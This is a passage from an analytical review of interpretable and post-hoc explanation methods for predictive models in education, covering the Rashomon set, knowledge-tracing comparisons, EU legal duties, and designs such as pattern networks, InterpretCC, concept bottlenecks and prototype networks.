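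A wrong explanation used as a basis for advice can waste weeks of a student's work, but a teacher can often catch the error by changing the student's record and running the model again. The second step of the argument is convincing when explanations are used to justify decisions, because there is less room for error. If a university gives each of 200 rejected applicants a reason and one in ten of the reasons is wrong, 20 people receive a false reason, and some may spend their appeal arguing about something that played no part in the decision.

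Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, describe education as inherently sensitive because learners are typically minors, the data record their behaviour in detail, and unfair decisions can have cumulative effects. Not every prediction about a student is high-stakes, though. If tutoring software picks an exercise that is too easy, it can adjust after the next answer. Gervet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, see no compelling reason to use a single model for everything. They would use the most accurate model, even a black box, to choose exercises, and a separate model to learn about the subject being taught. This would suit researchers, but a student couldn't find out from the second model why the first one had picked an exercise.

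Rudin also makes two objections to black boxes that hold even if the explanations are accurate. The first is that people often have to combine a score with facts that weren't included in the model. COMPAS scores don't take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. Similarly, a teacher who knows that a student was ill for three weeks needs to know whether the missed work has already lowered the prediction.

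The other objection is that long lists of inputs are more likely to contain mistakes. If each answer in a 130-question survey has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one error. Click logs don't have typing errors, but they can have other faults, such as the repeated rows in the ASSISTments data.

### The Rashomon set

The third step matters most, because a school might reasonably prefer a black box with imperfect explanations to a large loss of accuracy.

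The theoretical argument for this step concerns the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. The name comes from a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

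where $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models under consideration, $\hat{L}$ the error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ the model with the smallest error, and $\theta$ the extra error that counts as negligible. If the best model is wrong about 20% of students and $\theta$ is five percentage points, the set contains every model that is wrong about 25% or fewer.

Informally, if the set of good models (the Rashomon set) is large and varied, it probably includes an interpretable one. To make this precise, suppose the error changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between two models. A simple model within a distance $\delta$ of a good complex one then has at most $K\delta$ more error. If the Rashomon set contains several separate neighbourhoods of radius $\delta$, each contains a different simple model that is also accurate.

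However, the theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple one nearby, which is most of what a school would want to find out. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. They also prove a version in which the simple models are a random sample of all models, but call this setting artificial. This version gives little reassurance, because even the larger Rashomon sets in their experiments made up only about $10^{-37}$ percent of the decision trees considered, so a random sample would practically never include a good tree.

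The experiments are more helpful than the theorems. On 38 datasets, mostly with 15 to 25 features, Semenova and colleagues compared five kinds of model, from logistic regression to random forests. Where the Rashomon set was larger, all five performed within about five percentage points of one another. This suggests a quick check, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also describes. A developer runs several standard methods, and if they perform about equally well, searching for an interpretable model is worthwhile. The school should decide beforehand what "equally well" means, since a gap of five points is 50 extra wrong predictions among 1,000 students.

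A large Rashomon set is also a problem for interpretable models. Equally accurate models may flag the same student for different reasons, and some may not flag the student at all. Reading the chosen model shows why it flagged the student, but another model might have given a different reason. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can pick a model that makes sense to them. But it also lets a school pick the model whose reasons are least likely to cause complaints, much as it could pick a convenient explanation method.

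*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) links the existence of accurate simple models to noise. An outcome is noisy if cases with the same inputs can turn out differently. Complex models then tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, so developers have to use simpler ones, and many of these do about equally well. Student success is noisy because one of two students with identical records may fall ill before the exam. Rudin writes that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems "because they can't". Knowledge tracing is a good test of that claim because students guess some answers correctly and make mistakes on questions they know how to answer.

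### Simple models and deep knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing, the traditional method, uses four probabilities for each skill: that the student already knows it, that the student learns it from a question, that a student who doesn't know it guesses correctly, and that a student who does know it slips. A model of fifty skills has 200 parameters. Deep knowledge tracing instead uses a recurrent neural network with roughly 250,000 parameters. The 2015 paper that introduced it reported a 25% gain in AUC.

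Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, found that part of the gain probably came from inconsistent scoring. On the ASSISTments data, they measured an AUC of 0.73 for the traditional model, while the 2015 paper had reported 0.67. They then let the model forget skills, allowed students to differ in ability, and had an algorithm regroup the exercises into skills. The extended model beat the deep one on two of four datasets and lost on the other two, by margins of 0.01 to 0.05. The repeated rows probably inflated both models' ASSISTments scores.

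These additions made the model harder to use. Khajah and colleagues acknowledge that the additions required expert knowledge and a separate solution for each weakness, whereas the neural network needed neither. Their regrouped skills are easy to list, but *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) says the skills' interpretability is limited because a machine, rather than a person, defined them. Gervet and colleagues add that the extended model takes days to train on large datasets, while deep knowledge tracing takes less than two minutes.

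Gervet and colleagues also made a broader comparison, with nine datasets and a logistic regression based on counts of each student's earlier right and wrong answers. These are the AUCs:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish exercises | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| Algebra 2005 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
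| Squirrel AI mathematics | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Engineering statics | 0.819 | 0.829 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 0.751 | 0.771 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.702 | 0.731 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.714 | 0.770 |

The neural network did better than logistic regression when there were many students per question, or when the exact order of the answers mattered. In a separate test that varied the amount of Squirrel AI data, it overtook logistic regression at about a million answers. The network's largest lead, 0.056 on the 2017 data, came from a file that records repeated attempts at the same question. With only first attempts, the lead shrank to 0.016.

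So complex models can have an advantage on noisy data, contrary to Rudin's strongest statement, but it is usually small. The logistic regression is also less simple than it sounds, because it has a separate difficulty score for each of the 173,113 questions in the Algebra 2005 data. Each score has a plain meaning, but there are too many for a person to read.

Pavlik and Eglington, in *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing*, addressed this problem by using an algorithm to search for the features a logistic regression needs. Their models were more accurate than deep knowledge tracing on all three datasets, typically with orders of magnitude fewer parameters. Two of the datasets had only about 58,000 and 119,000 records, small enough that the earlier comparison would also favour simple models. The third had about 2.5 million, although part of the search used a 5% sample. Vie and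 Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, kept the neural network but simplified the part that turns its internal state into a prediction, which also improved accuracy.

Small differences in AUC may not matter to a school. Pavlik and Eglington point out that models with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.88 may lead to the same decisions about which skills a student has mastered. *Predicting Students' Future Success* cites research showing that the models that best predict a student's next answer aren't necessarily the best at estimating how students will do on a later test, which is closer to what a teacher cares about.

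For student records, the third step is right often enough that a school should ask for an interpretable model first, but not so often that the school can skip the comparison.

### Images and language

The case for interpretable models is harder to make for images and text. Rudin grants that very complex networks dominate both fields, and attributes this to the lack of noise in the data, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. A short list of rules about pixels would be useless, so the goal has to be a neural network with parts that people can understand. The 2018 paper describes one that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as a typical head or throat. Networks of this kind were harder to train than the black boxes they were based on, but about as accurate.

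Steerling-8B is a recent, similar example among language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built the eight-billion-parameter model for the company Guide Labs and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Before producing a word, the model passes information through a layer that represents concepts people can understand, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. In smaller models trained with widely varying amounts of computation, the layer imposed a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased. Steerling-8B's benchmark results were within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

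This weakens the assumption that an interpretable language model must be far less capable. But most schools would not call an essay grader that performed 10% worse "similar", and eight billion parameters is small compared with the leading models. The network that identifies which concepts apply also remains complex, and some information bypasses the named concepts.

### Interpretable neural networks and the five needs

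In *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) agree with Rudin that people should stop relying on post-hoc explanations, but they want to replace black boxes with interpretable neural networks rather than traditional models such as decision trees. They expect developers to keep preferring large pretrained networks, and they want education and medicine to benefit from advances in deep learning. They present Rudin as favouring traditional models and leave out the bird classifier, which is a neural network. They actually disagree with Rudin about where to start with ordinary student records, and the results from knowledge tracing give a school good reason to try a simple model before a new kind of network.

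Swamy and colleagues list five needs that explanations should meet when people use predictions to make decisions. The failures in the last column come from the studies described earlier:

| Need | Meaning | Failure of post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | It arrives within seconds | Counterfactual methods took about 30 minutes per student |
| Accurate | It reflects how the network decides, or comes with a level of confidence | Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed when the network lost its trained weights |
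| Actionable | It helps someone choose what to do | For eight students, the suggested change was a different age |
| Human-interpretable | People outside computer science understand it | Only 5.6% of surveyed data scientists could accurately describe a chart's score axis |
| Consistent | Similar cases get similar explanations | LIME's top-five lists for the same sepsis patient shared only about two features |

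The clearest advantage of an interpretable model is the accuracy of its explanations, because reading the model directly involves no approximation. It also gives the same explanation every time for the same student, although two similar students may still get different explanations.

Speed is a weaker objection to post-hoc methods, since plain gradients are quick to compute. Meeting the other two needs depends heavily on the model's inputs. A decision tree that flags a student because of age gives no better advice than a SHAP chart with age at the top, and a tree built on obscure click statistics may confuse a parent as much as a SHAP chart would. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that InterpretCC, one of their designs, is only as actionable as the features people give it.

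They also write that there is "no margin for error" in such applications. This standard is stricter than their second need, which allows an imperfect explanation if it comes with a stated level of confidence.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In 2018, Rudin objected that European rules required only an explanation, not an interpretable model, and left it unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or faithful. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this in February 2025, when it ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case that people can ask for the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It also suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, as counterfactual explanations do.

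The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or monitor tests for cheating. An automatic grader for real exams would normally count as high-risk. Software that only alerts a teacher to a struggling student is a less clear case.

Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for a school to interpret its output, and the school must assign competent people to oversee the system. If a decision the school bases on that output significantly harms a student's interests, the student can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

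These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so students will probably have to wait for it too.

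The AI Act doesn't require an interpretable model, so a school might try to satisfy it with a post-hoc explanation. Rudin considers two rules that would go further. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would make anyone introducing a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

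The weaker rule would suit a school buying software, because it doesn't require anyone to prove in advance that a simple model will do. But a vendor can run the simple model badly. This can happen without any intention to mislead, as in the first comparison with deep knowledge tracing, where the traditional model scored 0.67 although others obtained 0.73 with it. The school should therefore ask for the data and code, or have someone independent run the comparison.

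### The case for keeping post-hoc methods

Rudin's argument is about which model to build or buy, but many people have to deal with a model that already exists. A student rejected by a university can't wait for a better system, and a school can't rebuild a vendor's product. LIME, KernelSHAP and simple tests that change one input can work without the vendor's code if the school can run the model on altered records. Even Rudin's statement that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear must rest on outside analysis, because the company keeps the model secret.

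Interpretable models also take money and expertise to build. Rudin acknowledges that they can require difficult computation and knowledge of the field, and that many organizations have no analysts trained to build them. Auditing an existing model can be much cheaper, and a developer often needs only a rough explanation to know what to check.

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can also point out that the failures described in earlier sections are uneven, and that randomization tests and repeated runs can filter out the worst methods. Some explanations do well, such as the global rankings in the knowledge-tracing study by Padi and colleagues.

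This is a good case for using post-hoc explanations in audits, but a weaker one for using them to justify a decision about one student. A method that passes the tests on average can still give that student a false reason. Many of the tests also require access that outsiders don't have, such as the ability to randomize a closed model's weights or retrain it. A school using such a model can rerun the explanation with different random samples and alter records to check specific claims, but the vendor would have to run the other tests, ideally as a condition of the contract.

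## Interpretable models put to the same tests

Reading a model directly gives a faithful explanation only if people can read all of it, as they can with a short decision tree. Many networks that researchers call interpretable are only partly readable, so they need much the same tests as post-hoc explanations.

### A network made only of readable patterns

Pinto and Paquette built a neural network with no hidden learned parts. It detects when students game the system in an algebra tutor, using a year of records from 59 students. An expert had labelled 708 of 10,397 short clips of activity (6.8%) as gaming.

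In earlier work, researchers asked an expert to think aloud while looking for gaming. They turned the expert's reasoning into yes/no features of each action and then into 13 patterns. In one pattern, a student clicks through the hints looking for the last one, which gives the answer, then enters two similar wrong answers in a row.

The network learns patterns of the same kind. Each is a filter, a grid with a column for each of three consecutive actions and a row for each feature. A 1 means that the feature must be present, and a 0 means that it doesn't matter. Ordinary training would fill the grid with arbitrary numbers, so Pinto and Paquette add four penalties, $P_1$ to $P_4$, to the usual prediction error $E$. Each penalty has a weight $\gamma_i$ that sets how much it counts, and training minimizes the total:

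$$E + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \gamma_i P_i$$

- $P_1$ adds up $|W^2 - W|$ over all the numbers $W$ in the filters. This is 0 when $W$ is 0 or 1 and 0.25 when $W$ is 0.5, so it pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1.
- $P_2$ penalizes actions with many required features.
- $P_3$ penalizes an action that has to be two things at once, such as a hint request and a wrong answer.
- $P_4$ penalizes other combinations that can't occur, such as a detail about hints attached to an attempted answer.

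A conventional network would then combine the filters using another layer of learned weights, which an explanation would also have to cover. Pinto and Paquette use a matching layer with fixed weights instead. If a filter has $n$ ones and the best-fitting stretch of the clip contains $f$ of them, its score is

$$a = \sigma\big(t\,(f/n - 0.99)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $t$ sets how steep it is.

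The expert's pattern above has five ones: a hint request, a search for the last hint, a wrong answer, another wrong answer, and similarity between the two. Suppose a student answers one step correctly, looks for the last hint, enters 12, enters 13, and then gets the answer right. The filter slides along these five actions and finds all five features at the second, third and fourth. So $f/n = 1$, and with a steepness of 1,000 the score is almost exactly 1. If the second wrong answer had been 40, the filter would have found only four features, giving $f/n = 0.8$ and a score of practically 0. The layer's output is close to the highest score of any filter, so one complete match is enough to flag the clip.

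The penalties made training difficult. Learning eventually stalled, so the researchers restarted it 50 times, keeping the useful filters and replacing the rest. This produced 102,400 filters, of which 25,981 were right more than 30% of the time on the training clips. Only 1,359 of these were distinct, and 210 remained after the researchers removed those that a more general pattern already covered. They kept the best 132.

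They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement with the expert's labels:

| Detector | Kappa on test clips |
|---|---|
| Earlier machine-learning model | 0.218 |
| Pinto and Paquette's 132 patterns | 0.319 |
| 13 expert patterns | 0.330 |
| Several classifiers combined, using features based on the expert's reasoning | 0.376 |

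The network therefore did about as well as the expert patterns, but a less readable model did better than both. The comparison may not be exact, because the network handled only clips of exactly five actions, about 85% of the total. The network's kappa fell from 0.541 on the training clips to 0.319 on the test clips, although Pinto and Paquette write that it did not overfit. The expert patterns' kappa fell less, from 0.430 to 0.330.

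All of these scores are modest. About a third of the clips the network flagged were gaming according to the expert's labels, and the network missed 58% of the gaming. An explanation can therefore faithfully describe why the network flagged a clip even when the flag is wrong.

### Whether 132 patterns are intelligible

None of the learned patterns was the same as an expert pattern. On average, a learned pattern differed from an expert one in 13.5 cells of the grid. About seven of these differences are due to size, since learned patterns had 12.0 required features on average and three-action expert patterns had 4.9. The learned patterns differed from one another almost as much, by 12.9 cells on average.

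Learning the whole model would mean reading about 1,600 conditions, compared with about 66 in the expert's 13 patterns. Individual flags are easier to explain, because a teacher needs to see only the patterns that matched. Pinto and Paquette show how to turn a matched pattern into a few plain sentences. Explaining why the network did not flag a student is harder, because the full answer is that each of the 132 patterns had at least one condition that wasn't met.

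Long patterns can also lead to poor advice. A pattern stops matching when any one of its conditions fails, and the conditions include details such as whether the student moved to another part of the problem. A student might therefore avoid the flag by switching between parts of the problem from one guess to the next, and still learn no algebra. Counterfactual advice is unreliable for the same reason, because students can change their recorded behavior without learning the material.

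Teachers would also need to know how often each pattern is right. The 210 candidate patterns ranged in precision from 0.302 to 1.0 on the training clips, so a match could be strong or rather weak evidence.

Pinto and Paquette plan forward and counterfactual simulation tests with people but have not yet reported results, so although there is good evidence that the patterns are faithful, there is almost none that teachers can use them. The method also depends on features that mean something to people, and would have been much less useful with raw clicks as input.

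### Choosing features for each student

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, take a different approach. Their network chooses a few inputs for each case and makes its prediction from those alone. They built two versions:

- In feature gating, a first network (the gate) looks at all the features and gives each a yes or no. A second network sees only the features that got a yes.
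- In group routing, people first sort the features into groups, such as effort or regularity. Each group has its own small network, and the gate decides how much each one counts.

The output of group routing is a weighted sum, $\sum_i G(x)_i\, f_i$, where $f_i$ is the prediction from group $i$ and $G(x)_i$ is its weight. If effort has a weight of 0.7 and predicts a 0.2 chance of passing, and regularity has a weight of 0.3 and predicts 0.6, the student's predicted chance is 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.32. A group with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum.

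The researchers predicted success on four MOOCs from the first 40% of each course. Feature gating used only about a tenth of the 45 features for each student, so an explanation lists four or five. These are the balanced accuracies, in per cent:

| Course | Black box | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | 82.8 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Geomatics | 73.0 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| Household water treatment | 73.9 | 82.9 | 78.3 |
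| African cities | 74.9 | 77.8 | 72.1 |

These results suggest that a school need not give up much accuracy, although the last column overstates group routing's accuracy because it shows the best of three ways of grouping the features for each course. Averaged over the courses, the three groupings scored between 75.6% and 78.1%, and the black box scored 76.7%. Gating can also leave out too much. On a set of breast-cancer records, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 89.7% for the black box.

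Swamy and colleagues claim too much when they say their models allow statements that a prediction was made "because and only because" the case belonged to certain categories, since the gate uses every feature. Suppose the gate passes on only videos for students who enrolled early and only quizzes for students who enrolled late. Two students have both watched every video and solved few quizzes. The early one gets a high prediction based on videos, and the late one gets a low prediction based on quizzes. The late student's explanation includes only quizzes, although the enrolment date caused the difference between the two predictions.

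Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) describe this danger in *Have We Learned to Explain?* They show that when one network selects the features and another predicts from them, training the two together can let the first network encode the prediction in its choice of features. A school could look for this by changing a feature that isn't on a student's list and checking whether the list or the prediction changes.

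Feature gating also leaves the second network as a black box. Swamy and colleagues argue that this does no harm because the explanation is about which features the model used. But a teacher who learns that the prediction used "time spent on problems" still doesn't know whether more time raised or lowered it. If the school runs SHAP on the second network to find out, all the problems of SHAP return, though with five inputs instead of 45.

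### Networks with rules built in

Hooshyar and colleagues, whose criticism of SHAP and LIME is discussed above, recommend neural-symbolic models, which combine a network with rules written by people. The first of three studies, *Augmenting deep neural networks with symbolic knowledge* (Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang, 2023), used records from 427 players of a game that teaches computational thinking. Players program a mouse to collect cheese in a maze full of cats. Under the researchers' rules, a high score depends on programming concepts (loops and conditionals) and skills (debugging, simulation and functions). The researchers turned each rule into units of the network with large starting weights, then trained the network as usual.

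The network with rules was correct for 84.71% of the test players, and an ordinary network was correct for 83.53%. These percentages fit a test set of 85 players, which would make the difference one player.

The more interesting result is what the researchers found when they turned the trained network back into rules. It predicts a high score if

$$2.42\,(h_2 + h_3) + 1.77\,h_1 + 2.00\,\text{skills} + 0.83\,\text{concepts} > 4.64$$

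The two largest weights belong to $h_2$ and $h_3$, hidden units that the network could use for whatever improved its predictions. Both respond to the cheeses a player collects. The researchers had wanted to stop the network from relying on the number of small cheeses, since players can collect them by luck. If the inputs are raw counts, an average player's 63 small cheeses add about 6.2 to each of these units, and the 1.6 big cheeses add about 1.4. Even the unit called "skills" gives small cheeses some weight. The readable rules are useful because they show that the network only partly follows the theory, but they don't support the researchers' conclusion that it avoided relying on small cheeses.

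They used LIME to gather evidence that the ordinary networks relied on small cheeses, but they examined the other kind of network through extracted rules. Part of the contrast between the networks could be due to the difference in methods.

*Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest model in this line, Responsible-DKT, which adds two rules to deep knowledge tracing: three wrong answers on a skill suggest that the student hasn't mastered it, and two right answers in a row suggest that the student has. Training sets the weight of each rule. The data were 21,471 answers from 167 Estonian sixth-graders. With the full histories and all the training data, the model reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for ordinary deep knowledge tracing and 0.78 for the same design without the rules.

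The rules also reduced the share of prediction changes that went the wrong way, such as a rise after a wrong answer, from 44% in ordinary deep knowledge tracing to 36%. But the predictions fluctuated more, changing by 0.17 on average instead of 0.13.

The test set had only 30 students, and it isn't clear that the mastery rules produced the gain. The full model also averages a student's past answers on a skill, and the researchers found that it relied mainly on this average. If the version without rules also lacked the average, much of the gain may come from the averaging.

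Responsible-DKT still has a two-layer recurrent network at its core. To show how the parts fit together, the researchers drew a reduced version with one layer and one number for each skill instead of 16. To explain real predictions, they used gradient times input. They write that the model does not need post-hoc explainers such as SHAP, but gradient times input is itself a post-hoc method as this report uses the term. It is also one of the methods whose explanations changed when researchers merely shifted how the data were encoded. Adding rules made part of the model readable, but explanations of the rest still need the same checks.

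### Concepts that carry more than their names

Outside education, a common design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A first network $g$ scores the input $x$ on concepts that people have named, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray. A second model $f$, often a simple linear one, uses only those scores, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. A doctor who notices a wrong score can correct it and get a new prediction. A teacher could do the same for a student whom the model scored as "works irregularly" because of three weeks of illness.

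This works well if each score measures only the concept it is named after. But a score between 0 and 1 can also carry other information. Suppose a school's model has the concept "works regularly", and the second stage uses its score as the chance of passing. During training, the first network learns to give students who work regularly a score of 0.9 if they enrolled early and 0.7 if they enrolled late. Both scores mean "yes, works regularly", but the late students get a lower prediction because their enrolment date has leaked through a concept that has nothing to do with it.

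Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, and found that the obvious remedies did not fully prevent it. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the example, since both groups would get a 1. But it would also discard the uncertainty about borderline students, which can make the predictions worse.

The first network is a black box too. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined which parts of an image such networks used to score a concept, and found that these often didn't correspond to anything meaningful. They had to use post-hoc saliency methods to find this out, which weakens their evidence a little and shows that a concept bottleneck doesn't remove the need for such methods.

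Steerling-8B, the language model from August 2026 that Madsen and colleagues describe, has a much larger concept layer, with more than 33,000 concepts. Nobody can read them all, so a user would look at the few that contributed most to a particular word. A school that used such a model to mark essays could switch off the concept "informal language" and see whether the mark changed. That would show whether the model uses the concept, but not whether the concept detects informal language or something else, such as a regional dialect. Some information also bypasses the named concepts, so a list of them may be an incomplete explanation even if every name is right.

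### Examples that look alike to the network

Prototype networks explain a prediction by citing similar examples. The bird classifier that Rudin describes, from *This Looks Like That* (2019), scores how similar patches of a new photograph are to stored patches and adds up the scores for each species. The explanation might be that a bird is a cardinal because its head looks like the head in a stored picture of a cardinal.

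The network measures similarity on its own internal representation of the patches, which needn't match what people see. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) made barely noticeable changes to photographs, and the network then scored parts that look nothing alike as very similar. Ordinary JPEG compression also misled the network, so the problem doesn't require deliberate tampering. The explanation is still faithful in a narrow sense, because the network did use that similarity score. But a reader will assume that the two patches share something visible, such as a red crest, and the explanation doesn't establish that.

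A model that predicts which students will fail could have the same problem. The explanation "This student resembles Anna, who failed last year" sounds clear, but the teacher may think of Anna's missed quizzes even though the network matched the two students on the time of day they logged in. Showing the teacher which features make the two students similar would help, if the network compares students directly on those features.

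### Which failures disappear

How far design solves the problem depends on how much of the model it leaves hidden:

| Design | What people can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern network | Every learned pattern | Nothing that the network learned |
| InterpretCC | Which features or groups it used | Why the gate chose them, and how each network uses its inputs |
| Responsible-DKT | The rules and their weights | The recurrent network |
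| Concept bottleneck | The concept scores and their weights | How the network scores each concept |
| Prototype network | The stored examples and their weights | How the network measures similarity |
| Steerling-8B | Which named concepts contributed | How it detects them, and what bypasses them |

The pattern network doesn't need a simpler stand-in to explain it, so a teacher doesn't have to wonder whether the stand-in matches the model. Nobody has to run the model on students who couldn't exist. The same clip matches the same patterns every time, and two explanation methods can't contradict each other about which patterns matched. A small decision tree or a short list of rules offers these large gains too. For the other designs, these gains apply only to the middle column.

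Interpretable models can still be unstable. If a pattern has 12 features, a clip that contains all 12 is flagged but a clip that contains 11 is not, so nearly identical students can get opposite results. In InterpretCC, a feature whose score is close to the cut-off may appear on one student's list and not on another's. A readable model at least lets people see the cut-off, so a teacher who knows that a student missed it by one feature can treat the result with more caution.

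### Equally good models with different reasons

The 13 expert patterns and the 132 learned ones performed about equally well but had no patterns in common. Each set is perfectly faithful to its own detector, yet the two detectors could flag the same student for different reasons. Making a model interpretable by design therefore doesn't remove the problem of the Rashomon set.

Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining*, found the same thing across seven kinds of model. They predicted Estonian students' results on a national mathematics test in grade 7 from their skills and motivation in grade 3. On balanced data, the models predicted factual knowledge with 63% to 67% accuracy, a difference of about four students in a test set of roughly 100. A decision tree relied most on how many words a student could memorize, and a random forest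 on motivation from outside pressure. Several of the less readable models relied heavily on gender.

The researchers prefer their neural-symbolic model, which was 66% accurate, because it drew on a broader mix of motivation, thinking skills and earlier knowledge. However, they had built the network around a rule that results depend on exactly those things, so the mix reflects their theory at least as much as the data. Preferring a model for this reason may be a sensible way to choose among equally accurate models, as Rudin recommends, but the mix isn't independent evidence for the theory.

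InterpretCC makes this choice explicit. Its three groupings came from research papers, a theory of learning and GPT-4, and the model's accuracy on the signal-processing course was between 82% and 85% with each of them. One grouping might explain a prediction by a student's regularity and another by a set of features from a particular paper. A school should choose the grouping before it sees any predictions, just as it should choose a counterfactual method in advance.

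### What people do with a model they can read

For InterpretCC, 56 teachers compared explanations of predictions about four students. They rated feature gating 3.78 out of 5 overall and group routing 3.41, compared with 3.38 and 3.20 for the two older interpretable designs. The teachers saw no SHAP or LIME charts, so the study doesn't show that they would prefer InterpretCC to a post-hoc explanation. Swamy and colleagues also had to rework the older models' explanations considerably to make them understandable, and they acknowledge that presentation affected the ratings.

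*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* calls this the first known perception study of intrinsically interpretable models. It may be the first with teachers, but other researchers had already tested how well people use such models. Their results are less encouraging than the ratings.

The most thorough of these tests is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues. In a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw its formula, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose models that made nearly the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from what people saw.

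People who saw the formula with two features were best at working out what the model would predict, which is called forward simulation and is one of the tests that Pinto and Paquette plan. But they didn't follow the model's good predictions more closely than the others did. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct it than people who couldn't.

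The researchers think information overload is the likely cause. People who were busy following the formula may have overlooked that the apartment was odd, for instance because it had too many bathrooms for its size. Pointing out the unusual features reduced the problem. The participants were online workers with no stake in the result, and they knew far less about the apartment than a teacher knows about a student. Still, the finding seriously challenges the assumption that people will catch a model's errors once they can read it.

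Studies of other interpretable models found similar problems. The data scientists interviewed by Kaur and colleagues missed many of the planted faults, though about half were using a model that was interpretable by design. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested explanations of image classifiers, including prototype networks, and found that the explanations led people to trust wrong predictions as well as right ones.

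So if teachers passed a simulation test of the 132 patterns, it would show that they understand the detector, but not that they notice when it is wrong. To find that out, Pinto and Paquette would have to include clips that the network had wrongly flagged, and compare teachers who see the matching pattern with teachers who see only the flag. The apartment experiments also suggest a simple addition to any school's software, which is to show a note beside the prediction when a student's record is unlike those the model learned from, for example because it has three weeks with no activity.
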